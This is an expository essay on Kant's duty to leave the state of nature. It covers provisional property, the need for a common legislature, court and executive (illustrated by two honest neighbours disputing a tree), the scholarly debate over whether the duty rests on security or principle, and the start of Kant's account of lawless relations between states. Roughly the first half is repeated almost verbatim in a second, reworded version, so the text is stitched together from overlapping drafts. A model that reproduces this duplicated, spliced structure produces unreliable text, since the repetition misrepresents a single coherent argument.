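# Kant's duty to leave the international state of nature, and whether it requires a world authority

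## Why Kant thinks individuals must leave the state of nature

The Prussian philosopher Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) extended his theory of law from the single state to relations among states. He held that states live side by side in a lawless condition and have a duty to leave it. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), he argued that, according to reason, they can do so only by accepting public laws backed by force, as individuals have done, and forming a state of nations that would eventually include all the peoples of the earth. But a few lines later he settled for a voluntary league without coercive power, which he called the "negative surrogate" of that larger idea. Scholars still disagree about whether the league was a concession to the politics of his day or follows from some difference between states and persons. The answer depends on why he thought persons had to submit to common laws.

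The *Doctrine of Right* (1797), the first part of Kant's *Metaphysics of Morals*, gives his fullest account of why individuals must leave the state of nature. An old English translation calls it *The Science of Right*. Scholars cite Kant by the volume and page of the German Academy edition of his works, whichever translation they use, so 6:307 means volume 6, page 307. The *Doctrine of Right* is in volume 6 and *Toward Perpetual Peace* in volume 8.

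### External freedom and the right to coerce

Kant holds that every human being has exactly one right by birth, the right to freedom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Social and Political Philosophy* gives his definition of this freedom as "independence from being constrained by another's choice" (6:237), as far as everyone else can have the same under a universal law. This external freedom has nothing to do with whether the will is metaphysically free, and little to do with how many options a person has. A poor man whom nobody commands has it, while a well-fed slave lacks it even if his master is kind, because the master could stop being kind at any time.

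Right (*Recht*), for Kant, covers the enforceable conditions under which everyone's external freedom can coexist (6:230). It concerns only what people do to one another, not their wishes or motives. When two people trade, right requires that both choose the exchange freely, whether or not the buyer profits. Motives and ends are matters of virtue, so a man who keeps off his neighbour's land purely from fear of the police fulfils his duty of right but earns no credit for virtue. In *Theory and Practice* (1793), Kant derives external right entirely from freedom in people's dealings with each other and denies that it has anything to do with the happiness they all pursue. A ruler therefore cannot justify coercion by the good it does people.

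Kant argues that coercion is justified when it hinders a hindrance to freedom (6:231). An action is right if it can coexist with everyone's freedom under a universal law, and an action that fails this test hinders somebody's freedom. Coercion hinders freedom too, but when it stops such an action, it is consistent with the freedom of all. If a man blocks a public road and officers drag him off it, he loses only a liberty he had no right to.

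From this Kant concludes that every right comes with an authority to compel anyone who violates it. His example is a debt (6:232). A right to repayment means that the creditor may force the debtor to pay, not just appeal to his reason, and that this force is consistent with everyone's freedom, including the debtor's. A claim that nobody may rightly enforce is therefore not a full right, and Kant thinks most claims that people make without a state have this flaw.

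### Why possession without a state is only provisional

For Kant, a state of nature is a condition with no common lawgiver, judge or enforcer. It can be peaceful and include marriages, households and trade. In the civil condition, all parties live under public law with a common lawgiver, judge and enforcer. Kant's argument for leaving the state of nature begins with property.

If a stranger snatches an apple from someone's hand, he wrongs her whether or not she owns it, because he interferes with her body. Once she puts the apple down and walks away, her external freedom no longer protects it. She owns it only if a person who eats it in her absence wrongs her. Kant argues that such ownership must be possible (6:246). A rule against owning usable things would put them beyond use, even though using them is compatible with everyone's freedom. Freedom would then be restricting itself for no reason.

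Kant describes three steps by which a person comes to own a thing that has no owner (6:258–259). She takes control of it, she gives a sign that she means to keep others away from it, and a general will, the will of everyone together, makes it a law that others must respect her claim. She can do the first two alone, but she cannot supply the law. By appropriating a field she puts every other person under an obligation that they did not have before, and a single will cannot serve as a compulsory law for all (6:256), because to obey it would be to obey her. The law requires what Kant calls an omnilateral will, the united will of everyone whom the law binds. Two people who agree with each other are hardly better placed than one, because their joint will is still a partial will and cannot oblige outsiders (6:263).

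A. John Simmons, an American philosopher sympathetic to John Locke's theory of natural property rights, has objected that people put each other under obligations all the time without any such authority. They occupy a public tennis court, file a patent, or buy a rare stamp that others were saving up for. Ripstein (2009), in *Three Defects in the State of Nature*, a chapter of his book on Kant's legal philosophy, answers that the tennis court and the patent office are already public institutions, so these examples assume the authority that Simmons wants to do without. The stamp collector imposes no new obligation, because his rivals weren't free to take the stamp before he bought it either, and they have lost only the hope of buying it. Someone who fences an unowned field does impose a new obligation, because everyone else was free to walk across it before.

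An ancient agreement to divide up the earth, of the sort the natural lawyers Hugo Grotius and Samuel Pufendorf imagined, would not help either. It could bind later generations only if the people who made it had authority over them, and that authority is in question.

In a state of nature, what a person holds is hers only provisionally. A provisional right is one that she holds in anticipation of public law, and a conclusive right is one that public law has settled and secured. The provisional possessor still has a presumption in her favour, and she may resist people who disturb her while refusing to join her under a common law (6:257). Kant even bases the duty to leave the state of nature on these rights. If people recognised no acquisition there at all, he writes, they would have no duties about mine and thine, and so no obligation to leave (6:312–313). But provisional rights are weak. As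 Ripstein reads Kant, the owner may use force to keep what she physically holds, because an attack on it is an attack on her. If she uses force to recover something she no longer physically holds, however, others may treat that as aggression.

### Three defects and two honest neighbours

A boundary dispute shows what the state of nature lacks. Varden (2011), in *Coercion and the State*, asks whether the line between two properties runs north or south of a tree that each owner has always assumed was his. Ripstein discusses a similar case. Suppose that two neighbours, Anna and Bruno, have settled adjoining plots in a country without a government, and that both are scrupulously honest.

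Kant's principle is that one acquires land by taking control of it, but this does not settle what counts as control. Anna thinks that clearing the ground does, and Bruno thinks that grazing cattle on it does. Both are acting in good faith, and reason alone cannot settle their disagreement. Kant calls first acquisition one of the hardest problems to solve, because nothing determines how much a person has acquired (6:266). Somebody has to choose a rule, and if Anna chooses it, Bruno is subject to her choice. The remedy is a legislature that chooses the rule in the name of both. Ripstein describes this defect more broadly than Varden does. He thinks the basic problem is unilateral choice, so even a perfectly clear rule would not bind Bruno if it came from Anna alone.

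Even if Anna and Bruno agree on a rule, such as that land extends as far as its first holder ploughed, they can disagree about how it applies. Suppose that in the first autumn Anna ploughed up to a tree on one side but stopped short of it on the other. A second rule about how to apply the first would itself need a third, so each of them has to judge whose tree it is, and neither has to defer to the other. If Bruno gives way because he hates quarrelling, there is peace, but his temperament, not a law, has settled the boundary. If Anna fells the tree, she is enforcing her own opinion, and Bruno may resist. They could sensibly ask a third neighbour to arbitrate, but either of them could still walk away, and nobody else would have to accept the result. They lack a judge whose verdict is final. A court can be wrong, as Ripstein points out, but its decision settles the matter because it decides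 with everyone's authority.

Finally, suppose that nobody disputes the boundary. Anna still has no assurance that Bruno will show the same restraint she does, and Kant holds that without that assurance she has no obligation of right to stay off his land (6:256). Thomas Hobbes similarly argues that whoever keeps a bargain first risks being exploited. But Ripstein distinguishes the two arguments, since Hobbes describes a problem of strategy while Kant is concerned with what people can owe each other. If Anna respects Bruno's property while he remains free to use hers, she lets her goods serve his purposes. This would breach a duty Kant takes from the Roman jurist Ulpian, not to make oneself a mere means for others (6:236). Anna may still choose to respect Bruno's property out of generosity, but he cannot demand that she do so.

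An executive provides the assurance by enforcing the same law on Anna and Bruno. Ripstein emphasizes the remedy more than the threat of punishment. If Bruno takes Anna's plough, it is still hers, just as a man who misses a noon appointment still has to turn up at a quarter past. An authority that dependably gets the plough back makes her ownership effective. Varden adds that hired guards could not do this, because a private force would restrain everyone except itself.

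Each remedy needs the other two. If Bruno could ignore a court's verdicts, Anna would be foolish to submit to them, and on Kant's view she would be failing to stand up for her rights. Without a legislature, judges and police would be acting on their own choice. Without a court, a legislature and police would leave the dispute over the tree unsettled. Ripstein takes this to be Kant's reason for dividing a state into three powers, and it differs from the familiar argument that divided power is harder to abuse.

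Kant never calls the right to one's own body provisional, because nobody has to acquire a body, and to defend it is simply to repel whoever invades it. Ripstein argues that this right is still imperfect in a state of nature, because each person judges for herself whether she is under attack. Two people can use force against each other while each sincerely believes the other is the aggressor. Finding out who moved first would not settle the dispute, since the right to self-defence depends on whether the apparent threat was wrongful, and nobody has the authority to decide that for both. Promises not to attack offer little protection either, because a non-aggression pact is a contract, and in a state of nature no one may enforce a contract any more than a claim to land.

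### Doing no wrong to each other, and wrong in the highest degree

Kant argues at 6:307 that nobody has to leave others' possessions alone unless they guarantee him the same restraint, and that he need not wait to learn from bitter experience how they behave. People who intend to stay in lawless freedom do each other no injustice even when they fight, since each claims only the liberty that the others claim too. But they do wrong "in the highest degree" by wanting to remain in a condition in which nobody's possessions are safe from violence.

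Kant holds that people who feud in the state of nature do each other no wrong, yet act wrongly if they want to remain there. He explains this apparent contradiction in a note, using a case from war. An army accepts the surrender of a fortress and then, against the agreed terms, maltreats the garrison as it marches out. If the other side later does the same, the army has no grounds for complaint. But both sides have done something worse than injure an opponent, because they have robbed the idea of right of its validity and handed everything over to violence. Kant calls an injury to a particular victim a material wrong. It is a formal wrong to destroy, or refuse to create, the conditions under which anyone could have secure rights. If Anna and Bruno feud over a tree with no court in reach, neither can accuse the other of theft, but both act wrongly if they would rather keep feuding than accept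 a court.

Kant argues that people who cannot avoid living side by side must leave the state of nature and enter a civil condition. He calls this the postulate of public right. Capps and Rivers (2024) explain in *The Postulate of Public Right* that this is a perfect duty, which people owe to each other and may compel each other to fulfil. In earlier writings and lectures, Kant had spoken only of a principle. Capps and Rivers take the change to "postulate" to mean that reason has to presuppose an ideal of public right before anyone can recognise actual statutes and courts as law.

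Kant argues that if it must be possible to own things, then an owner may force anyone with whom she has a dispute over them to join her under a civil constitution (6:256). Locke had denied this. He thought a person who prefers the state of nature may be foolish but wrongs nobody, and that only his own consent can make him a subject. Kant does not require actual consent. When Anna forces Bruno to accept a common court, the court's authority comes from both of them and binds her as much as him, so she does not become his master.

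Kant saw that conquerors could use the right to compel others into a civil union as an excuse. The duty to enter one holds only between people who cannot avoid each other. If the earth were an endless plain, people could scatter and never need a common law (6:262), but it is a globe, so they keep meeting. The duty is harder to apply when newcomers choose to go to a distant people. Kant asks whether Europeans may use force to bring such people, including Native Americans, into a civil union, and he rejects the proposal as a "flimsy veil of injustice" that lets a good end excuse any means (6:266). This passage is in tension with the general right to compel. Kant does not say how near a neighbour must be before that right begins, which matters to anyone who would apply it to whole peoples.

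### The dispute over the ground of the duty

B. Sharon Byrd and Joachim Hruschka, in their 2010 commentary on the *Doctrine of Right*, base the right to force others into a civil condition on security. As Varden reconstructs their argument in a review of the book, reason can in principle tell people what belongs to whom, so they could act justly without a state. In practice, however, self-interest and ignorance cloud their judgment, and nobody's possessions are safe. Each person must therefore start from a "presumption of badness", treating others as dangerous until they show otherwise, and may defend himself in advance. Submitting to coercive law gives others the security that cancels this presumption. The presumption still applies to anyone who refuses, so the others may force him into the civil condition.

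The section where Kant states the duty contains good evidence for this reading. He quotes a Latin maxim that everyone is presumed bad until he has given security to the contrary. He adds that a man can observe in himself the human inclination to play the master over others, and that he may use compulsion against people who threaten him by their very nature. According to a student's transcript of his 1784 lectures on natural law, Kant went further and said that a civil condition would not be necessary if all human beings were just by nature and had the same insight into right (27:1381).

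Varden, Ripstein and Japa Pallikkathayil defend the opposite view, that even good people cannot settle their rights alone. They rely mainly on 6:312, where Kant denies that any fact about human malice makes public coercion necessary. However well-disposed and law-abiding people may be, he writes, before they have a public legal order they can never be secure against violence from one another, because each has a right to do what seems right and good to him. His sentence covers peoples and states as well as individuals. Anna and Bruno fit this passage exactly, because their honesty does not settle where the boundary lies.

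Pallikkathayil reaches the conclusion without relying on property. She doubts that freedom alone proves that people must be able to own land or tools, since a world without owners would not deprive anyone of anything already theirs. Rights over one's own body are different, because a person without them could have no rights at all. Yet their limits are also unclear. She takes up Ripstein's question of whether I wrong someone standing at the edge of a cliff if I startle him by shouting, and how loud a shout would have to be to wrong him. Someone has to decide, and in her view neither party has the standing to decide for both. If she is right, the case for a civil condition does not depend on Kant's argument that ownership must be possible.

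Varden's strongest objection to Byrd and Hruschka borrows from Locke. If justice is possible without a state, a man who stays outside one and harms nobody may be imprudent, but he has done nothing wrong, and imprudence gives nobody a right to coerce him. If he becomes threatening, his neighbours may strike first in self-defence, but this does not give them a right to make him a citizen. He might even prefer a life in which everyone keeps the right of pre-emptive attack. Varden concludes that the security reading fails to justify what Kant most wanted to justify, which is forcing people into a civil condition.

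One answer open to a defender of the security reading is that Kant says private right has the same content in both conditions (6:306) and that its laws in the state of nature contain formally what they prescribe in the civil condition (6:312–313). This supports Byrd and Hruschka's claim that the state secures rights and does not invent them. But it fits Varden's view almost as well, because a principle such as "respect what others have taken under their control" can be the same everywhere without settling who owns the walnut tree or anything else on the boundary.

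The other answer meets the Lockean objection directly. If I may shoot a man who threatens me, surely I may take the milder step of demanding that he submit to the same law as I do. A person who refuses all security keeps his neighbours permanently at his mercy, so his refusal is more than a private imprudence. This version of the argument blunts Varden's objection, and I find no reply to it in her review. But it makes refusal wrongful because it leaves others dependent on one man's choice, as they would be even if he were a saint. Pressed far enough, the security argument therefore becomes the argument from principle that it was supposed to replace.

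## Why Kant thinks individuals must leave the state of nature

Immanuel Kant (1724–1804), the Prussian philosopher famous for his theory of knowledge and his ethics, also developed a theory of law that covered relations among states as well as the single state. He held that states live side by side in a lawless condition and have a duty to leave it, but it is unclear what they should enter instead. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795) he argued that reason leaves states only one way out, which is to accept public, enforceable laws, as individuals have done, and so form a state of nations that would eventually include all the peoples of the earth. In the same passage he settled for a voluntary league without coercive power, which he called the "negative surrogate" of that larger idea. Scholars still disagree about whether the league was a concession to the politics of his day or follows from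 some difference between states and persons. The answer depends on why he thought persons had to submit to common laws.

The *Doctrine of Right* (1797), the first part of Kant's *Metaphysics of Morals*, gives his fullest account of why individuals must leave the state of nature. Most scholars now use that title; *The Science of Right* comes from an old English translation. They cite Kant by the volume and page of the German Academy edition of his works, so 6:307 means volume 6, page 307 of that edition, whichever translation a reader uses. The *Doctrine of Right* is in volume 6 and *Toward Perpetual Peace* is in volume 8.

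### External freedom and the right to coerce

Kant holds that every human being is born with exactly one right, the right to freedom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant’s Social and Political Philosophy* renders his definition of this freedom as "independence from being constrained by another's choice" (6:237), as far as everyone else can have the same under a universal law. This external freedom has nothing to do with metaphysical free will, and little to do with how many options a person has. A poor man has it if nobody commands him, but a well-fed slave lacks it even if his master is kind, because the master could stop being kind at any time.

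Right, Kant's word *Recht*, covers the enforceable conditions under which everyone's external freedom can coexist (6:230). It concerns what people do to one another, not their wishes or motives. Both parties to a trade must choose it freely, for example, but the buyer need not profit from it. Virtue concerns motives and ends. A man who keeps off his neighbour's land only because he fears the police has fulfilled his duty of right, though he earns no credit for virtue. In *Theory and Practice* (1793), Kant derives external right entirely from freedom in people's dealings with each other and denies that it has anything to do with the happiness they all pursue. A ruler therefore cannot justify coercion by the good it does people.

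Kant justifies coercion in a few lines (6:231). An action is right if it can coexist with everyone's freedom under a universal law, and an action that fails this test hinders somebody's freedom. Coercion also hinders freedom, but when it stops such an action, it is consistent with the freedom of all. Kant calls this hindering a hindrance to freedom. For example, if officers drag away a man who is blocking a public road, he loses only a liberty that he never had by right.

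Kant concludes that every right comes with an authority to compel whoever violates it. His example is a debt (6:232). A creditor with a right to repayment may force the debtor to pay, not just appeal to his reason, and this force is consistent with everyone's freedom, including the debtor's. A claim that nobody may rightly enforce is therefore not a full right, and Kant thinks most claims people make without a state are of this kind.

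### Why possession without a state is only provisional

Kant uses "state of nature" to mean a condition with no common lawgiver, judge or enforcer. Such a condition may be completely peaceful, and it can contain marriages and households. In the civil condition, all parties live under public law and share a lawgiver, a judge and an enforcer. Kant's argument for leaving the state of nature and entering the civil condition begins with property.

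If a stranger snatches an apple from a woman's hand, he interferes with her body, so she can object without claiming to own the apple. Once she puts it down and walks away, her external freedom no longer protects it. She owns it only if someone who eats it in her absence wrongs her. Kant argues that this kind of ownership must be possible (6:246). A rule against anyone owning usable things would put them beyond use, although using them is compatible with everyone's freedom, so a law based on freedom would restrict freedom for no reason.

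Kant describes three steps by which a thing without an owner comes to have one (6:258–259). A person takes control of it. She gives a sign that she means to keep others away from it. And a general, or omnilateral, will, the united will of everyone whom the law binds, makes it a law that others must respect her claim. She can take the first two steps alone, but not the third. By appropriating a field, she puts every other person under an obligation that they did not have before, and a single will cannot serve as a compulsory law for all (6:256), because to obey it would be to obey her. Two people who agree with each other are hardly better placed, because their joint will is still partial and cannot oblige outsiders (6:263).

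A. John Simmons, a philosopher sympathetic to John Locke's theory of natural property rights, has objected that people put each other under obligations all the time, for example by occupying a public tennis court, filing a patent, or buying a rare stamp that others were saving up for. Ripstein (2009), in *Three Defects in the State of Nature*, a chapter of his book on Kant's legal philosophy, answers that public tennis courts and patent offices are public institutions, so the first two examples depend on the authority that Simmons wants to do without. The stamp collector imposes no new obligation, because his rivals already had to leave the stamp alone before the sale and have lost only the hope of buying it. Someone who fences an unowned field does impose a new obligation, because others were free to walk across it before.

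An ancient agreement to divide up the earth, like those the natural lawyers Hugo Grotius and Samuel Pufendorf imagined, would not help either. It could bind later generations only if the people who made it had authority over them, and that authority is in question.

So a person in a state of nature has only provisional rights to what she holds. She has them in anticipation of public law, and they become conclusive once public law settles and secures them. Until then she has a presumption in her favour, and she may resist people who disturb her possession while refusing to join her under a common law (6:257). Kant rests the duty to leave the state of nature on these provisional rights, because if people recognised no acquisition there, they would have no duties about mine and thine, and so no obligation to leave it (6:312–313). But the rights are limited. As Ripstein reads them, the owner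 may use force to keep what she physically holds, because an attack on it is an attack on her, but if she uses force to get back something that has left her hands, others may treat that as aggression.

### Three defects and two honest neighbours

A boundary dispute shows what the state of nature lacks. In *Coercion and the State*, Varden (2011) asks whether the line between two properties runs north or south of a tree that each owner has always assumed was his. Ripstein discusses a similar case. Suppose the neighbours, Anna and Bruno, are scrupulously honest and have settled adjoining plots in a country without a government.

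On Kant's principle, one acquires land by taking control of it, but the principle does not specify what counts as control. Anna thinks that clearing the ground does, and Bruno thinks that grazing cattle on it does. Both are acting in good faith, and reason alone does not determine which rule to adopt, just as it does not determine whether two travellers who meet on a road should pass on the left or the right. Somebody has to pick a rule, and if Anna picks it, Bruno is subject to her choice. The remedy is a legislature that picks the rule in the name of both. Ripstein describes this defect more broadly than Varden does. He thinks the basic problem is unilateral choice, so even a perfectly clear rule would not bind Bruno if it came from Anna alone.

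Even if Anna and Bruno have a rule, say that land extends as far as its first holder ploughed, they may disagree about how it applies. If Anna's plough turned the soil on one side of the tree in the first autumn and stopped short on the other, the rule doesn't settle whose tree it is. A second rule about how to apply the first would need a third. Anna and Bruno each have to judge, and neither owes deference to the other's judgment. If Bruno gives way because he hates quarrelling, there is peace, but his temperament has fixed the boundary rather than any law. If Anna fells the tree, she is enforcing an opinion, and Bruno may resist. They could ask a third neighbour to arbitrate, and sensible people would, but either of them may still walk away, and nobody else has to accept the result. They lack a judge whose verdict is final. As Ripstein points out, a court can be wrong, but its decision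 settles the dispute because the court decides with everyone's authority.

Suppose, finally, that nobody disputes the boundary. Anna still has no assurance, meaning a reliable guarantee, that Bruno will show the same restraint she does, and Kant holds that without it she has no obligation of right to stay off his land (6:256). Thomas Hobbes similarly argues that whoever keeps a bargain first may be exploited, but Ripstein distinguishes the two arguments because Hobbes describes a problem of strategy, while Kant is concerned with what people can owe each other. If Anna respects Bruno's property while he remains free to help himself to hers, she lets her goods serve his purposes. Kant takes from the Roman jurist Ulpian a duty not to make oneself a mere means for others (6:236), and one-sided restraint would breach it. Anna may choose to be generous, but Bruno cannot demand that she be.

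An executive that enforces the same law on Anna and Bruno supplies the assurance. Ripstein emphasizes the remedy more than the threat. If Bruno takes Anna's plough, it is still hers, much as a man who misses a noon appointment still has to turn up, and an authority that dependably gets the plough back makes her ownership effective. Varden adds that hired guards could not replace this authority, because a private force would restrain everyone except itself.

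Each remedy needs the others. If Anna accepted the verdicts of a court that Bruno could ignore, she would again be subjecting herself to his choice. Without a legislature, judges and police would be acting on their own choice, and without a court, the dispute over the tree would remain unsettled. Ripstein takes this to be Kant's reason for dividing a state into three powers, which differs from the familiar argument that divided power is harder to abuse.

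Rights over one's own body are more secure than acquired rights. Nobody has to acquire a body, and defending it only means repelling whoever invades it, so Kant never calls this right provisional. Ripstein argues that it is still imperfect in a state of nature, because each person judges for herself whether she is under attack. Two people can use force against each other, each sincerely believing the other is the aggressor. Finding out who moved first would not settle the matter, since the right to self-defence depends on whether the apparent threat was wrongful, and nobody has the authority to decide that for both. Promises not to attack offer little protection either, because a non-aggression pact is a contract, and in a state of nature no one may enforce a contract any more than a claim to land.

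### Doing no wrong to each other, and wrong in the highest degree

Kant brings these points together at 6:307. Nobody, he writes, has to leave others' possessions alone unless they guarantee to do the same for him, and he need not wait for bitter experience to teach him how others behave. As long as people intend to stay in lawless freedom, they do each other no injustice even when they fight, since each claims only the liberty that the rest also claim. Yet they do wrong "in the highest degree" by wanting to remain in a condition where nobody's possessions are safe from violence.

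Kant explains this apparent contradiction in a note, using a case from war. An army accepts the surrender of a fortress, then breaks the terms by mistreating the garrison as it marches out. If the other side later does the same, the army has no grounds for complaint. Yet both sides have done something worse than injure an opponent, because they have denied the idea of right any validity and handed everything over to violence. Injuring a particular victim is a material wrong. Destroying, or refusing to create, the conditions under which anyone could have secure rights is a formal wrong. If Anna and Bruno feud over the tree with no court in reach, neither can accuse the other of theft, but both act wrongly if they would rather keep feuding than accept a court.

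People who cannot avoid living side by side must therefore leave the state of nature and enter a civil condition. Kant calls this the postulate of public right. *The Postulate of Public Right* (Capps and Rivers 2024) explains it as a perfect duty, which people owe to each other and may compel each other to fulfil. Capps and Rivers think the word "postulate" is important because Kant had spoken only of a principle in earlier writings and lectures. They take the new word to mean that reason must presuppose an ideal of public right before anyone can recognise actual statutes and courts as law.

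Kant argues that if it must be possible to own things, then an owner may force anyone with whom she comes into dispute over them to join her under a civil constitution (6:256). Locke had denied this. He thought a person who prefers the state of nature may be foolish but wrongs nobody, and that only his own consent can make him a subject. Kant does not require actual consent. If Anna forces Bruno to accept a common court, she does not become his master, because the court acts in the name of both and binds her as much as him.

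Kant saw that conquerors could easily use the right to compel others to leave the state of nature as an excuse. The duty to leave holds only between people who cannot avoid each other. If the earth were an endless plain, people could scatter and never need a common law (6:262), but it is a globe, so they keep meeting. The case is different when newcomers choose to go to a distant people. Kant asks whether Europeans may use force to bring such peoples, including Native Americans, into a civil union, and he rejects the proposal as a "flimsy veil of injustice" that lets a good end excuse any means (6:266). This passage is in tension with the general right to compel. Kant does not explain how close a neighbour must be before the right begins, and the answer matters to anyone who would apply it to whole peoples.

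### The dispute over the ground of the duty

In their 2010 commentary on the *Doctrine of Right*, B. Sharon Byrd and Joachim Hruschka argue that one person may force another into a civil condition for the sake of security. On Varden's reconstruction in her review of the book, reason can in principle tell people what belongs to whom, so they could act justly without a state. In practice, self-interest and ignorance cloud their judgment, and nobody's possessions are safe. Each person must therefore start from a "presumption of badness", treating others as dangerous until they show otherwise, and may defend himself in advance. A person cancels this presumption by submitting to coercive law, which gives the others security. If he refuses, they may force him into the civil condition.

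The section where Kant states the duty contains good evidence for this reading. There he quotes a Latin maxim that everyone is to be presumed bad until he gives security to the contrary. He adds that a man can observe in himself the human inclination to play the master over others, and that he may use compulsion against people who threaten him by their very nature. Kant went further in his 1784 lectures on natural law, which survive in a student's transcript. He said that a civil condition would not be necessary if all human beings were just by nature and had the same insight into right (27:1381). Ripstein quotes the remark, although it counts against his reading.

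Varden, Ripstein and Japa Pallikkathayil defend the opposite view, that even good people cannot settle their rights alone. Their strongest textual evidence is 6:312, where Kant denies that any fact about human malice makes public coercion necessary. However well-disposed and law-abiding people may be, he writes, without a public legal order they can never be secure against violence from one another, because each has a right to do what seems right and good to him. His claim covers peoples and states as well as individuals. He calls such a condition devoid of justice rather than unjust. Anna and Bruno, who are both honest, are in this condition. Varden also cites 6:267 against Byrd and Hruschka, who trace the general will that validates property to humankind's original common possession of the earth. Kant writes there that the law that divides up the land can come only from a will in the civil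 condition.

Pallikkathayil's argument for leaving the state of nature does not rely on property. She doubts that freedom alone proves that people must be able to own land or tools, since a world without owners deprives no one of anything that is already theirs. Rights over one's own body are different, because a person without them could have no rights at all. But their limits are unclear too. She takes up Ripstein's question of whether a man wrongs someone at the edge of a cliff by shouting and startling them. Someone has to decide how loud is too loud, and she thinks neither party has the standing to decide for both. If she is right, the case for a civil condition survives even if Kant's argument for ownership fails.

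Varden's strongest objection to Byrd and Hruschka borrows from Locke. If justice is possible without a state, a man who stays outside and harms nobody does no wrong, however imprudent he is, and imprudence gives nobody a right to coerce him. If he becomes threatening, his neighbours may strike first, but their right of self-defence does not include a right to make him a citizen. He might even prefer a life in which everyone keeps the right of pre-emptive attack. The security reading would then fail to justify forcing people to leave the state of nature.

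One reply in defense of that reading cites Kant's view that private right has the same content in the state of nature and the civil condition (6:306), which supports the claim that the state secures rights rather than inventing them. But this passage fits Varden's view almost as well, because the principle that people must respect what others have taken under their control can be the same in both conditions without settling who owns the tree.

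The other, more direct answer to the Lockean objection is that if Anna may attack a man who threatens her, surely she may take the milder step of demanding that he submit to the same law as she does. A person who refuses to give others any security keeps his neighbours permanently at his mercy, so his refusal is more than a private imprudence. This does weaken Varden's objection, but the refusal is now wrong because it leaves others dependent on one man's choice, as they would be even if he were a saint. Pressed this far, the security argument becomes the argument from principle that it was meant to replace.

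Ripstein reads the Latin maxim as a rule about what people owe each other, under which nobody has to act on the assumption that others are virtuous, whatever they are really like. He sets the lectures aside because by 1797 Kant had made the civil condition a requirement of reason, independent of human nature. The lectures are thirteen years older, which supports him, and Capps and Rivers warn that student transcripts need careful handling. Still, Kant also published the remark about playing the master in 1797, five pages before he denied that malice was the issue. Capps and Rivers describe the manuscript he sent to the printer as disordered and perhaps padded with older drafts, which might explain the mismatch, though nobody can show that it does. The argument from principle has clearer textual support and better reasoning behind it, but Kant plainly also thought that people were dangerous.

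The readings differ on whether neighbours need a common authority to fulfil the duty. If the duty exists only because of insecurity, neighbours who could verify each other's peaceful conduct, or protect themselves well enough, might not need one. If it exists because no party may settle rights for the others, trust and verification are not enough, since they leave open who decides the next dispute.

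George Pavlakos takes another position in "Democratic Law in the State of Nature" (Blog of the APA, 2026). He argues that wherever people's freedoms have to fit together, they already jointly author the norms between them, even before any institutions exist. The state of nature would then lack institutions but not omnilateral lawgiving. On this account, Anna and Bruno owe each other a jointly made rule from the day they become neighbours. But Pavlakos leaves it to institutions to give such norms a determinate form, which Anna and Bruno need to settle a quarrel over a tree.

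### Republic, despotism and barbarism

Power alone does not make a civil condition. In his *Anthropology* (1798), Kant sorts political conditions by how they combine freedom, law and force (7:330–331). A republic has all three. Despotism has law and force without freedom, barbarism has force without law or freedom, and anarchy has law and freedom without force. These are ideal types, and actual societies mix them.

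In *Toward Perpetual Peace*, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises the passage (8:352), Kant holds that a republic separates the executive from the legislative power, whereas a despot both makes and enforces the laws and so presents a private will as the public one. A republic need not be a democracy. A monarch could legislate in the people's name while ministers carried out the laws, although Kant thought an elected legislature best. He considered paternal government, which treats citizens as children, the most despotic kind (6:316–317).

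A warlord who disarmed Anna and Bruno and awarded the tree as he pleased would end their quarrel, but he would also put both under one man's choice, which is barbarism. Obeying him might be prudent, but his force would be one more act of unilateral choice, as Ripstein argues about any unconstrained executive. If he governed by published laws of his own making, they would live under a despotism. Even under a despotism, Kant denied subjects any right to rebel, on the ground that the existing state embodies whatever right there is. Many readers dislike this position. He did leave subjects the freedom to criticise their rulers in print, which he called the only safeguard of the people's rights (8:304).

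## Why Kant calls relations between states lawless

Anna and Bruno can end their quarrel by accepting a common legislature, court and police. Suppose they do, and the people on the other side of the mountains do the same. Each country now has a civil condition inside its borders, but there is none between the two countries. If their governments disagree about who owns the mountain pass, Kant thinks they are in a state of nature, as Anna and Bruno were.

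Kant makes this claim in §54 of the *Doctrine of Right* (translated by W. Hastie in 1887 as *The Philosophy of Law*). He writes that states are by nature in a non-juridical condition with one another. This is a condition of war, in which the stronger prevails, even when nobody is fighting. As with individuals in the state of nature, no state wrongs another in this condition, but the condition itself is wrong in the highest degree, and neighbouring states have a duty to leave it.

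### War without fighting

In *Toward Perpetual Peace*, Kant denies that the absence of hostilities amounts to peace (8:348–349). As long as neighbours have no common law, the threat of fighting persists, so they have to establish peace deliberately. In a note to his book on religion (6:97), he makes this point by correcting Hobbes, who he says should have called the natural condition a state of war rather than a war of all against all. Everyone in it wants to be the judge of his own rights and has only his own strength to secure them, so everyone has to stay armed.

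On this definition, two countries can be in a condition of war even if their border has been quiet for a century, because if they had a serious dispute and neither negotiated a settlement nor gave way, only force would be left. Kant says that a peace treaty ends one war but leaves the condition of war in place, because somebody can always find a pretext for the next one (8:355). He adds that victory never determines who was right.

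Ripstein makes this central to his account of war. McMahan, in *The Battle of the Lexicons*, a reply to Ripstein, quotes his formula that war is "the condition in which force decides". Ripstein holds that aggressive war is always wrong because it initiates that condition. The two countries with the quiet border have not initiated it, but Kant objects that they remain in it. The University of Toronto's summary of Ripstein's book *Kant and the Law of War* describes the wrong as "entering or remaining" in such a condition, which would include them.

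### Lawless, violent, unjust

A lawless condition need not be violent, and its members need not be wicked (6:312). In *Kant on Just War and 'Unjust Enemies'*, Shell (2005) criticises scholars who miss this, including one who suggests that the duty to leave such a condition might not immediately apply to a small and very peace-loving people.

A lawless condition can also have rules. Diplomats of Kant's time cited Grotius, Pufendorf and the Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel, whose treatises set out when states could go to war. Kant calls these writers "tiresome comforters" (8:355). Their codes have no legal force, because states are not under any common external coercion, and he knows of no state that gave up a plan because of them. Still, he finds it remarkable that governments cite them. A government that defends its invasion in the language of right concedes that it needs a defence, and Kant takes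 this as evidence of a moral disposition that may one day prevail. But treaties and learned books do not settle disputes in a lawless condition, however many there are, because nobody's reading of them binds both sides.

Kant's wording varies on whether this condition is unjust. At 8:355 he says that one cannot exactly declare the state of war unjust, since each state judges its own case. But in a note a few pages earlier he uses the Latin for an unjust condition, and in §60 of the *Doctrine of Right* he calls the state of nature "a state of injustice". These statements are compatible if the first is about material wrong and the others are about formal wrong, the distinction Kant illustrated with the fortress. A state that seizes a disputed pass does its rival no injustice that anyone could establish, but both states act wrongly if they want to remain in this condition.

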